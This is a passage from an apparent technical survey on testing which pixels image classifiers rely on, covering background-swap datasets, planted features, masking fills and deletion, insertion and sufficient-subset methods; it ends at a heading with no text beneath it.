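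Newer networks still depend on the background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a transformer with advanced pre-training, had a larger background gap than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone. The paper's design, which finds the object and masks the rest of the image before classifying, had a gap of only 2.4 points.

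*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training an image network on pictures with captions. Its own method lost 17.21 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, compared with 18.09 for SigLIP and 18.67 for InfoNCE. On Mixed-Same, the losses were 5.95, 7.03 and 6.57 points, respectively. Subtracting the Mixed-Same loss from the Mixed-Rand loss gives background gaps of 11.26, 11.06 and 12.10 points. LeVLJEPA loses least on both altered sets, but SigLIP has the smallest gap, so the choice of control changes the ranking.

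Other recent papers use ImageNet-9 to study analysis methods. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that differ only in their backgrounds. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes 48 networks fine-tuned on four versions of the dataset, including Mixed-Rand and objects without backgrounds, so that they would vary widely in how much they depend on the background. A tester can use such a collection to check whether a test ranks the networks in the expected order.

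Mixed-Rand doesn't distinguish between random backgrounds that nearly suit the object and those that don't suit it at all. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built ImageNet-OOC1k to separate the two. It contains 12,321 cut-out objects and 1,137 backgrounds. To make the backgrounds, they removed the object from each image and filled the hole with generated content. They used ten trained classifiers to measure how different the object's class is from the background's original class, and ranked every pairing by that difference. Across 35 networks, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. The networks they name, such as ResNet-50 and CLIP, date from before 2025.

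The steady decline depends on how one measures similarity. The curve had a different shape when Bersch and colleagues used distances from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Six networks averaged 13.3% accuracy from backgrounds alone, far more than in the test with white rectangles. The two studies used different networks, but a white patch may also mislead a network in a way that a plausible filling does not.

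### Planted features

Masks show where the object is, but not whether the test's result is right. To check the result, the experimenter can build images in which only a known part carries information about the label. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) does this with BlockMNIST, where each image is a stack of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same square of crossed lines in both classes, so it has no information about the label. The block on top is chosen at random.

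Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, which they could not have done without using the digit. Shah and colleagues also set the null block to zero and found that almost no predictions changed. A good relevance test should therefore show that the networks rely on the digit's block but not on the null block. We cannot grade the test more finely than by block, because a network could tell 0 from 1 by checking only for ink in the middle.

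The random placement also matters because masking the same region in every image would make both halves look equally important, when only the digit matters in any one image. Masking the top half removes the digit from half of the images and the lined square from the rest. If the network guesses when the digit is missing, accuracy falls to about 75%, and masking the bottom half gives the same result. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in heatmaps based on how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. For standard networks, these heatmaps highlighted both blocks when placement was random, but only the digit when it was always on top.

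### What planting does not settle

Planting a feature in the images controls how it relates to the label, but doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. In the earlier example, squares A and B both matched the label perfectly, yet one network relied only on A. The dataset therefore doesn't provide the ground truth a tester needs about the trained network.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that designing the data is not enough to determine which parts of an image a network uses. The researchers placed relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge of the image. They trained a network to 100% accuracy on the training set, but it used only the objects at the edge. A test that found no reliance on the central objects would have been correct, but anyone who graded it by the design of the data would have marked it wrong.

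Earlier planted datasets have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) aimed to establish the relative importance of features by comparing pairs of networks and pairs of images. In one case, the network classifies backgrounds, but the object in front also matches the label and is supposed to count as important. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could rely on the background alone. They also examined a set of dog and bird images whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly. Its makers had claimed that only the background should count, but a network trained on the set did well with the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

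Zhou and colleagues' solution is to make accuracy itself the evidence. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add a mark to the image according to the new label. A network that ignores the mark cannot expect an accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

p* is 50% when r = 0.5, because the original picture is then useless, and 80% when r = 0.8. A network can beat this limit by luck on a small test set, with a probability given by the binomial distribution. If the limit is 80%, the chance of getting at least 180 of 200 test images right without the mark is about 1 in 10,000.

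They trained 100 networks on photographs of easily confused bird species with r = 0.5, planting a watermark, blur, noise or a shift in colour or brightness. Accuracy passed 95% in 70% of the runs, so those networks must have relied almost entirely on the planted change. The region has to cover every place where the change could appear. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom, a network can identify the second class by the absence of a mark at the top.

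This setup gives the strongest guarantee available for an ordinary trained network and is a good trial run before testing the network of interest. But it reveals little about how networks behave on natural data, because with random labels the bird itself is no longer a competing cue.

### Watermarks and salience

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, kept that competition. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the first, a translucent watermark covers part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appears on half of each, so it is unrelated to the class. The third has no watermarks. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC, with dogs as the positive class.

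| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks tied to class | Tested with unrelated watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated to class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The score of the networks in the top row falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops matching the class, which is evidence that they learned the watermark. Networks trained with unrelated watermarks show no such fall. The 0.92 alone is not proof, since networks trained without a watermark reached 0.90. Adding a watermark also lowered the scores of the networks in the bottom row, which had never seen one and could not have learned to use it, so a lower score in an inference-time test does not by itself show that a network relies on the watermark.

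Clark and colleagues then asked whether attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance, could distinguish these networks. If the scores reflect informativeness (a feature's statistical link to the label), the watermark should score much higher in networks trained on images where it was correlated with the class. If they reflect salience (how much a feature stands out visually), the watermark's score should differ little between networks.

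The scores depended much more on the watermark's salience than on its relation to the class. For all five methods and all three kinds of training, pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in its score, while whether training had tied it to the class or left it unrelated explained only 2–3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a similar pattern. When Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones, the networks classified equally well, but two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

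The experiments used one type of convolutional network and default settings, so other combinations may do better. Still, a tester who picks the hypothesised feature from a heatmap may end up testing whatever is brightest or has the sharpest edges. The learned shortcut was easy to detect from the AUROC table, which required no heatmap.

The unrelated watermark can also help a classifier predict the class. Suppose s is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and w is +1 or −1 at random. One pixel shows s + w and another shows only w. The first pixel alone gives 75% accuracy, because its value is 0 half the time and the classifier then has to guess. With both pixels, the classifier can subtract w and be right every time. The second pixel therefore has a predictive relevance of 0.25, although it is unrelated to the class and useless alone. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, and a translucent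 watermark over an animal could act as one. A separate block like BlockMNIST's is a safer choice for a feature that should fail the test, because it covers nothing informative.

### Faces and words

HappyFaces is a benchmark in which two features match the label perfectly during training. Each labelled image shows either a smiling face with the word HAPPY written on it or an unsmiling face with the word SAD. The benchmark is meant to measure concept extrapolation, the ability to extend a concept from narrow training examples to cases where it could mean more than one thing. An algorithm also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with SAD or an unsmiling face with HAPPY. It must use these to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words.

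Because the face and the word occupy different parts of the image, an entrant in a competition to discover features could crop out the word and train one classifier on the face, then crop out the face and train another on the word. That would be cheating, because the entrant, not the algorithm, would have worked out what the two features are. Cropping is legitimate in a relevance test, where the hypothesis comes from the tester's knowledge, but a successful test gives no evidence that the method could have found the features unaided.

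The conflicting images are also useful for testing an ordinary network. If it outputs "happy" for an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY, the word has outweighed the face. The network may still use the face when the word is gone, so the tester also has to mask the word to find out.

### Networks with known weights

An experimenter who sets a network's weights by hand can know exactly which pixels it uses. Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional network with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters that counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. Every pixel in the coloured patches affects the output equally, so a tester can grade a method pixel by pixel. A method that passes this test may still fail on trained networks, whose workings are much less tidy.

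No single dataset answers every question, so a tester may need one to check the test and another to apply it.

| Question | Suitable dataset | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed region help to predict the label? | MNIST or aligned UTKFace | Nobody knows the right answer in advance |
| Does a network rely on small details in ordinary photographs? | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | The tester must supply the masks |
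| Does a network rely on a part such as ears or wheels? | RIVAL10 | Outlines are approximate, and test images overlap with ImageNet |
| Does a network rely on the background? | ImageNet-9, or ImageNet-OOC1k for degrees of mismatch | Compare pasted images with other pasted images |
| Does a test wrongly flag a useless region? | BlockMNIST | The answer is known for whole blocks, not for pixels |
| Does a test detect a feature that a network must be using? | The relabelled bird photographs of Zhou and colleagues | Only networks that beat the accuracy limit count |
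| Does a score reflect what a network learned or what stands out? | The three watermark datasets of Clark and colleagues | An unrelated watermark may still help prediction |
| Which of two matching features does a network follow? | HappyFaces, using the conflicting images | Following one does not mean ignoring the other |
| Does a test find the exact pixels that a network uses? | The colour-counting images and network of Zhang and colleagues | Trained networks may behave differently |

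## What to put in place of removed pixels

Once the tester has chosen the images and masks, they have to give every masked pixel a new value. No value is neutral, because some leave traces of the feature and others add something new that the network reacts to.

### Constants, means and noise

The simplest replacement is a constant colour, usually black or grey. It removes everything inside the region but adds a flat patch with sharp edges, which few photographs contain. The usual argument for black is that its pixel values are zero, so they contribute nothing when the network multiplies them by its weights. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, object that black is an arbitrary choice if only part of the image is masked or if the network also adds constants to its sums. Many programs also subtract the dataset's mean colour from each image before the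 network receives it, so an input of zero represents the mean colour rather than black.

The mean colour is less extreme and usually contrasts less with its surroundings, but it still produces a flat patch. It also may not be a typical value. If a pixel is black in half the images and white in the other half, its mean is a grey that the pixel never has.

Filling each removed pixel with a random colour also removes all the content, but it adds speckle. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a correlation of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, while independent noise has a correlation of zero. Noise therefore moves the image far from the training data, even if each pixel's colour is ordinary.

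### Blur and interpolation

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the original pixels around it. This removes fine detail without adding strong contrasts, so the image stays closer to the training data. However, rough colours and shapes survive. Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs using a filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and could still roughly tell what the photographs showed. If blurring a region leaves the prediction unchanged, the network may still be using the colours and shapes that remain there.

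Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, where they search for sufficient pixels. Blurring alone leaves weak texture and colour cues, so they mix the blur with a second copy of the same photograph that they have warped, flipped and recoloured. But the second copy may put fur from the dog's back where the head used to be.

Interpolation uses only the pixels that remain. In ROAD ("Remove and Debias"), Rong and colleagues' procedure for grading attribution methods, each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

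x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When some neighbours are also missing, their values are unknown, so a program solves the equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't learn to recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

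To test how easily filled pixels could be detected, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find them in CIFAR-10 images. The network made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour, and many more when it was interpolated. That test removed pixels at random, so many still had original neighbours. A solid region is harder to disguise. Before noise is added, every filled value is an average of its neighbours, so none can be lighter than the lightest pixel around the hole or darker than the darkest. A dog's head becomes a smooth patch with no edges or texture.

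### Generated content and dropped patches

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with new content that suits the rest of the picture. A good model removes the original pixels and leaves an image close to the training data, but what it adds is harder to predict. Given a dog's body without a head, it may well generate another dog's head, and an unchanged prediction is then little evidence of whether the network relied on the original head. Rong and colleagues preferred interpolation partly because it doesn't require training a generative model.

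Vision transformers make it possible to remove pixels without replacing them. A typical one cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete the tokens for the removed region and keep the others in their original positions. This removes all the content of those patches and adds no pixels. The network receives fewer tokens than in training, but when Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with half the tokens missing, it responded to removal much as the ordinary one did, which suggests that the shift from training conditions is small.

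Token dropping doesn't work for convolutional networks, because they slide their filters over a complete grid of pixels. It is also coarse. Jain and colleagues drop a token if the mask touches any part of its patch. If patches are 16 by 16 pixels, masking a feature of the same size that straddles four patches removes four times the intended area.

### The ideal replacement

Each of these fills produces a single altered image. The ideal is an average over many. Let f(X) be the probability that the network gives to the class under test, and let x be the original image. The ideal output after removing S is

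v_S(x) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x outside S]

The tester keeps the pixels outside S, fills in S in every possible way, and runs the network on each completed image. The tester then averages the outputs, weighting each one by how often its completion occurs with those surroundings. There is no distribution shift, because the source of the data could produce all of the completed images.

If f is the best possible predictor, meaning that it outputs the true probability of the class given the image, this average is exactly the probability of the class given only the pixels outside S. The extra loss under cross-entropy therefore equals the predictive relevance of S. For an ordinary trained network, the average can still hide reliance, as it did with squares A and B.

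The main obstacle is that nobody knows the distribution of the missing pixels given the rest of the image. A colour region of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and no dataset has enough photographs that differ only in that region to estimate their distribution. The tester has to use a generative model instead, and its errors affect the result. The tester also needs more than one completion per image. For a probability between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over n independent draws can be as high as 0.5/√n, so reducing it to 0.05 may take 100 completions. A test on 5,000 images could therefore require generating 500,000 completions and running the classifier on each one.

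### A dark cat and a black patch

Images made of a single row of four pixels are enough to show how the replacements differ. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. In half the images, a dark grey cat covers the first two pixels, giving them the value 0.2. All other pixels show a pale wall with the value 0.8. The network scores each image by its average darkness (1 minus the mean pixel value) and outputs "cat" when the score is above 0.4. It classifies every original image correctly.

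The table shows what happens when the tester removes the cat. The blur averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and the interpolation omits the noise.

| Replacement | Pixels | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.50 | Cat |
| Black | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 | Cat |
| White | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.10 | No cat |
| Mean of those positions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.35 | No cat |
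| Blur | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.45 | Cat |
| Interpolation | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.20 | No cat |
| Ideal: draws given the wall | Cat or wall, equally often | 0.35 on average | Cat in half the draws |

Covering the cat with a black patch raises the network's "cat" score from 0.50 to 0.60, because the patch is darker than the cat. A tester who used only black would conclude that the cat counts as evidence against "cat". On a picture of the bare wall, the same patch raises the score from 0.20 to 0.60, and the network wrongly classifies the picture as a cat.

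Filling with the mean gives the ideal score only because this score is a simple average of the pixels. It doesn't give the ideal output, because the network never outputs "cat" with the mean fill but does for half the draws. In general, a network's output on the average of several images differs from the average of its outputs on those images.

### Evidence from trained networks

In 2022, Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. When half of each image was blacked out, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.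 The transformer classified it as a flatworm or, in one case, a sea slug.

This effect is called missingness bias. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. Filling the patches with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

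The two networks differed in both their design and how patches were removed from their input. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. It was much less biased than the ResNet but more biased than when they dropped the tokens, so only part of the improvement comes from avoiding replacement pixels.

The bias also affects tests of whole objects. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects each network still predicted. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's list of objects more than dropping the tokens that covered them changed the transformer's. Some of the ResNet's changes may reflect reliance on people as a clue to other objects, but this experiment doesn't show how many, and a tester could easily attribute all of them to that reliance.

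The fill can also change which parts of the image seem important. The attribution method LIME switches off regions of an image at random, fits a linear model to the network's outputs, and uses the model's weights as importance scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours for the switched-off regions. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would.

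Rong and colleagues found that the fill changed which attribution methods looked best. They ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 twice, once by removing the pixels each method scored highest and once by removing those it scored lowest. With a fixed colour and no retraining, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so they could hardly both be right. Interpolation raised the correlation to 0.58, though agreement between the rankings doesn't prove that either is right. They attribute much of the earlier disagreement to class information carried by the shape of the mask.

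The correct attributions are known for the hand-built network that counts coloured pixels. Zhang and colleagues used it to test occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. Occlusion passed their accuracy threshold when the fill was the true background colour, a very dark grey of (20, 20, 20) on a scale up to 255, but failed when the fill was black. They also ranked attribution methods by an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance, and compared this ranking with the true one. The correlation was 0.42 for a version of the network that ignores unknown colours and 0.02 for a version that reacts to them unpredictably.

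### Black against blur on VGG-16

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri compared two fills, black and a blurred copy of the image, in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. They used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the 151 photographs it classified correctly out of a sample of 200. They ranked the pixels using five attribution rules and a random map. For each ranking, they kept only the top k% of pixels, replaced the rest with each fill in turn, and plotted how many photographs the network still classified correctly.

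The two sets of curves start at different points. With no pixels kept, all the black images are identical, so the network predicts the same class for all of them and can be right only for photographs of that class. The blurred images still differ, and the network may recognise some of them without help from the ranking. The same success rate therefore means something different under each fill, and has to be compared with the random map's curve for that fill. At 100%, all the curves meet because every pixel is kept.

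Gibaru and Nyiri conclude that keeping pixels in this way gives higher scores to maps that cover the object. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, they report that the top 10% of pixels on a blurred background preserved the correct class in 47% of photographs under one rule and 41% under another. The blurred background may have contributed to these results, so they don't show that a tenth of the pixels would be enough on other backgrounds.

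### Explanations that depend on a baseline

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue against switching to a better fill when grading an explanation. They point out that most attribution methods compute their scores relative to a baseline, a reference image that stands for the absence of features. If the evaluator then removes pixels by interpolation, the test no longer uses the comparison on which the scores are based. They add that with generative models, the evaluator loses precise control over what changes in the image.

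Integrated Gradients shows the problem clearly. The method starts from a baseline b and adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path to the real image x. For the standard straight path, the score of pixel i is

(x_i − b_i) × (average sensitivity of the output to pixel i along the path)

and the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). The baseline is typically black, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, note. Every black pixel then scores exactly zero, whatever the network does with it. If the cat is black, its fur gets no credit. An interpolation test would replace the fur with wall, find a large effect and mark the explanation down, although the scores correctly describe a comparison with black.

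Using black in the test as well would match the attribution method's baseline, but the test would then also miss reliance on black features, because painting black fur black changes nothing. Cai and colleagues' objection therefore matters most when someone is grading an attribution method against its own baseline. It matters much less when the tester chose the feature in advance and has no baseline to match. The result still depends on the replacement, so the tester should report that the classifier "relies on the cat rather than on wall" or "rather than on a black patch".

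### Two replacements and random regions

No fill is safe in every case, so the tester should repeat the test with at least two that fail in different ways. Black and the mean colour are a poor pair, because both create flat patches and produced the same bias in Jain and colleagues' ResNet. Blur and a constant colour are a better pair, because blur tends to leave information behind and a constant colour tends to add an artefact. If accuracy falls by a similar amount under both, the fill is less likely to be the cause. If it falls only under the constant colour, either the artefact caused the fall or the blur left enough of the feature for the classifier to use. The tester then needs another fill, such as interpolation, to tell which.

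The other control is to mask random regions of the same size and shape, in the same images and with the same fill. Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when the tester masks dogs' heads, and from 90% to 70% when masks of the same shape cover random regions instead. Then only 10 of the 30 percentage points lost are specific to the head, but without this control a tester could attribute all 30 to the head.

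The way pixels are removed can greatly affect a test's results. Jain and colleagues blacked out the top-ranked regions from four LIME explanations: the ResNet's own, one from a second ResNet with a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four. When they repeated the test on the transformer by dropping tokens, removing the regions from its own explanation changed the most predictions, and removing the random regions changed few.

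The control regions should not overlap the hypothesised feature. Their placement otherwise depends on the question. Regions elsewhere on the dog test whether the head matters more than other parts, and regions in the background test whether it matters more than the surroundings. The tester should also check how much the fill changes the pixels in each region, because a black patch changes a bright wall far more than it changes a black dog.

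The control regions should also lie about as far from the centre of the image as the head does, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes a map that ranks pixels by closeness to the centre and ignores both the network and the content of the photograph. On an insertion test with ResNet-50, where higher is better, this map scored 0.577, compared with 0.467 for plain saliency, which uses the network's sensitivity to each pixel, and 0.352 for a random map. A head near the middle of the frame could therefore beat random regions through its position alone.

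## Deleting or keeping pixels in a trained network

After choosing a feature, a set of images and a fill, the tester can run an inference-time test by deleting the feature, keeping only the feature, or masking pixels step by step in order of importance.

### Deletion, preservation and ranked removal

In a deletion test, the tester runs the network on each image, runs it again with S masked, and compares the outputs. The simplest measure is the fall in accuracy, but this can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and masking S turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 86%, although at least 80 predictions have changed. The tester should therefore also count changed predictions.

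Accuracy also misses any effect too small to change the predicted class, so many testers also record confidence, the probability the network gives the class it predicted for the whole image. Jiang and colleagues showed that this matters more for some networks than others. They removed patches one at a time from their minimal sufficient sets and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the network's original confidence. ResNet50 had an average of 297 such sets per image, while Swin-T, a transformer, had 7,268. A network like Swin-T can lose much of its evidence and still predict the same class, so accuracy alone may not reveal the loss. The difference was smaller when they filled the removed patches with grey instead of a blur, with averages of 234 for ResNet50 and 1,374 for Swin-T.

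A preservation test masks everything except S and records how often the original class survives, and with what confidence. The result needs a floor for comparison, because a network gives every class some probability even when the image has no content. Jiang and colleagues rescale a score s as

(s − b) / (t − b)

where t is the network's average confidence on whole images and b is its average on fully blurred ones. If t is 0.85, b is 0.05 and the network's confidence with only S visible is 0.45, the rescaled score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5.

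If the tester has a ranking of all the pixels, usually from an attribution method, they can change the image gradually. For a deletion curve, they mask the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes confidence fall quickly. For an insertion curve, they start from a fully masked image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes confidence rise quickly. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up the result. With T equal steps and confidences p₀ to p_T, it is

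AUC = (1/2T) × [(p₀ + p₁) + (p₁ + p₂) + … + (p_{T−1} + p_T)]

The table gives invented curves with five points, so T is 4.

| Share of pixels masked or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranked order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, ranked order | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

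For the top row, the sum in brackets is 1.30 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 2.40, and dividing by 8 gives 0.30. The ranking beats a random order by 0.15.

Very different curves can have the same area under them. Confidences of 0.90, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 also give an area of 0.30, but masking the top quarter of the pixels lowers confidence by 0.30 instead of 0.50. For a hypothesised feature that covers a quarter of the image, the height of the curve at 25% is more informative than the area.

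Whether a low or high deletion score is good depends on which pixels the tester masks first. Trędowicz and colleagues report two deletion scores for their method. They masked the highest-ranked pixels first for one, so its low score of 0.257 is good, and the lowest-ranked pixels first for the other, so its high score of 68.1 out of 100 is also good. Masking the lowest-ranked pixels first produces the same images as an insertion curve, in reverse order, if both use the same fill.

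### Searching for a sufficient subset

So far the tester has supplied the subset or the ranking. A search can instead look for pixels that preserve the prediction by themselves. The best-known method is Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), which Carter and colleagues used in their study of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A subset S qualifies if it is minimal and

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with everything outside S masked, f_c is the probability of the class that the network predicted for the whole image, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99.

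The search uses backward selection. Starting from the whole image, the program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then masks the one whose removal lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. Then it restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

For example, suppose the confidence is 0.05 when four pixels, a, b, c and d, are all masked, and that they add 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.04 respectively when visible. The program masks d, then c, b and a. Restoring a raises the confidence to 0.45, then restoring b raises it to 0.75, and restoring c raises it to 0.95. With τ at 0.9, the sufficient subset is {a, b, c}.

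Choosing the first pixel takes four runs of the network, and choosing the others takes three, two and one. An image of p pixels takes p(p + 1)/2 runs, or about 525,000 for a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels. Carter and colleagues could process such an image in 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would take about 4 billion runs.

Batched Gradient SIS is a faster version of the method for ImageNet. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, estimates how masking each pixel would affect the confidence. The program then masks the k pixels that seem to matter least and repeats. For an image of p pixels, this takes about p/k gradient calculations instead of on the order of p² runs of the network. With k = 100, that is roughly 900 calculations per photograph, and a batch of 32 photographs took one to two minutes. The final subset is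 still certain to reach the threshold, because the program checks it on the network, but it may be larger than the one an exhaustive backward selection would find.

### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues trained three designs of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and searched for subsets of pixels that gave at least 99% confidence. For ResNet18, these subsets averaged 2.5% of the image, or about 26 pixels. To compare accuracy across the whole test set, they then kept the top 5% of pixels in every image, or about 51, as ranked by backward selection, and replaced the rest with the mean value. On ImageNet they kept 10%, selected with the batched method. They also trained new networks on images reduced in the same way. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and of Inception v3, another convolutional network, on ImageNet.

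| Images used in training | Images used in testing | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | Inception v3, ImageNet (10% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Whole | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Whole | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

The ResNet18 trained on whole images lost almost no accuracy when it received only its selected pixels, and its confidence was slightly higher on average. With the same number of random pixels, it did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

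People had trouble classifying images from the selected pixels alone. Four participants classified 100 reduced images and scored 19.2% with 5% of the pixels (51 pixels), 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People score about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images. However, the search chose the pixels to suit a network, and people might do better with 51 pixels chosen to suit them. The comparison therefore shows that these subsets mean little to people, but not that people need more pixels than networks do.

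Other networks also did poorly on these pixels. On the pixels selected for one ResNet18, a second ResNet18 scored 25.8%, ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%.

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. The average ranged by class from 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Many of these pixel subsets lay outside the object. For a pizza, the pixels followed the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

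Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They argue that these patterns are real regularities of the benchmarks, so test accuracy does not expose the problem. A network that depends on them may fail on photographs from another source. In ImageNet images, the pixel subsets are concentrated near the borders, which they take as a sign that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds.

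That last inference is weakened by the search method's effect on which pixels are selected. On CIFAR-10, the batched method also picked mostly pixels near the edges, but an exhaustive search on the same ResNet18 selected pixels in a different pattern. Both methods found sufficient subsets. The border pixels are enough for Inception v3, but another search might have found a sufficient subset nearer the middle.

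### Distribution shift and retraining

Masking 95% of the pixels is an extreme distribution shift. The search makes this worse, because it compares a vast number of masked images and keeps those that happen to give high confidence. The pixel subsets it finds could reflect only how the network happens to respond to unfamiliar inputs, not any pattern in the data.

Carter and colleagues raise a version of this objection, noting that convolutional networks are often overconfident. When they adjusted the networks' confidence to match their accuracy more closely, the average subset for ResNet18 grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, which is still far too little for a person to interpret. Their main reply is the retraining test. New ResNet18 networks trained only on the selected pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of test images. There was no distribution shift between training and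 testing for these networks, so the subsets must carry information that predicts the class.

The results on random pixels show how large the shift had been. The original ResNet18 scored 10.1% when given a random 5% of each image, but networks trained on such images scored 51.3%. The original network's low score therefore came largely from its inability to handle these images, not from a lack of useful information in the pixels. On ImageNet, retraining Inception v3 on a random tenth of each image raised its score from 0.8% to 64.5%, only 7 points below the result for selected pixels.

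Retraining provides better evidence about the data than about the original network. When Carter and colleagues gave whole images to the ResNet18 networks trained on selected pixels, accuracy was only 20.9%. They point out that whole images are unlike the images these networks were trained on, and that the new networks may not rely on the same features as the original. The original network may also use the selected pixels differently when the rest of the picture is there. To find out whether it needs them, a tester would have to mask those 51 pixels and leave the other 973.

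Part of the 95.0% may come from which pixels were selected rather than from their content. A ResNet20 trained on ResNet18's selected pixels scored 94.9%, more than the 92.5% it reaches when trained and tested on whole images. The extra accuracy most likely comes from the selection, which can reveal the class because the search chose pixels to support ResNet18's prediction.

Two remedies made the subsets larger: averaging the outputs of several networks, and dropping a random fifth of the pixels from every training and test image. Carter and colleagues suggest that an average of several networks needs the separate patterns each one relies on, which would explain both its larger subsets and its higher accuracy.

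### Larger regions and newer networks

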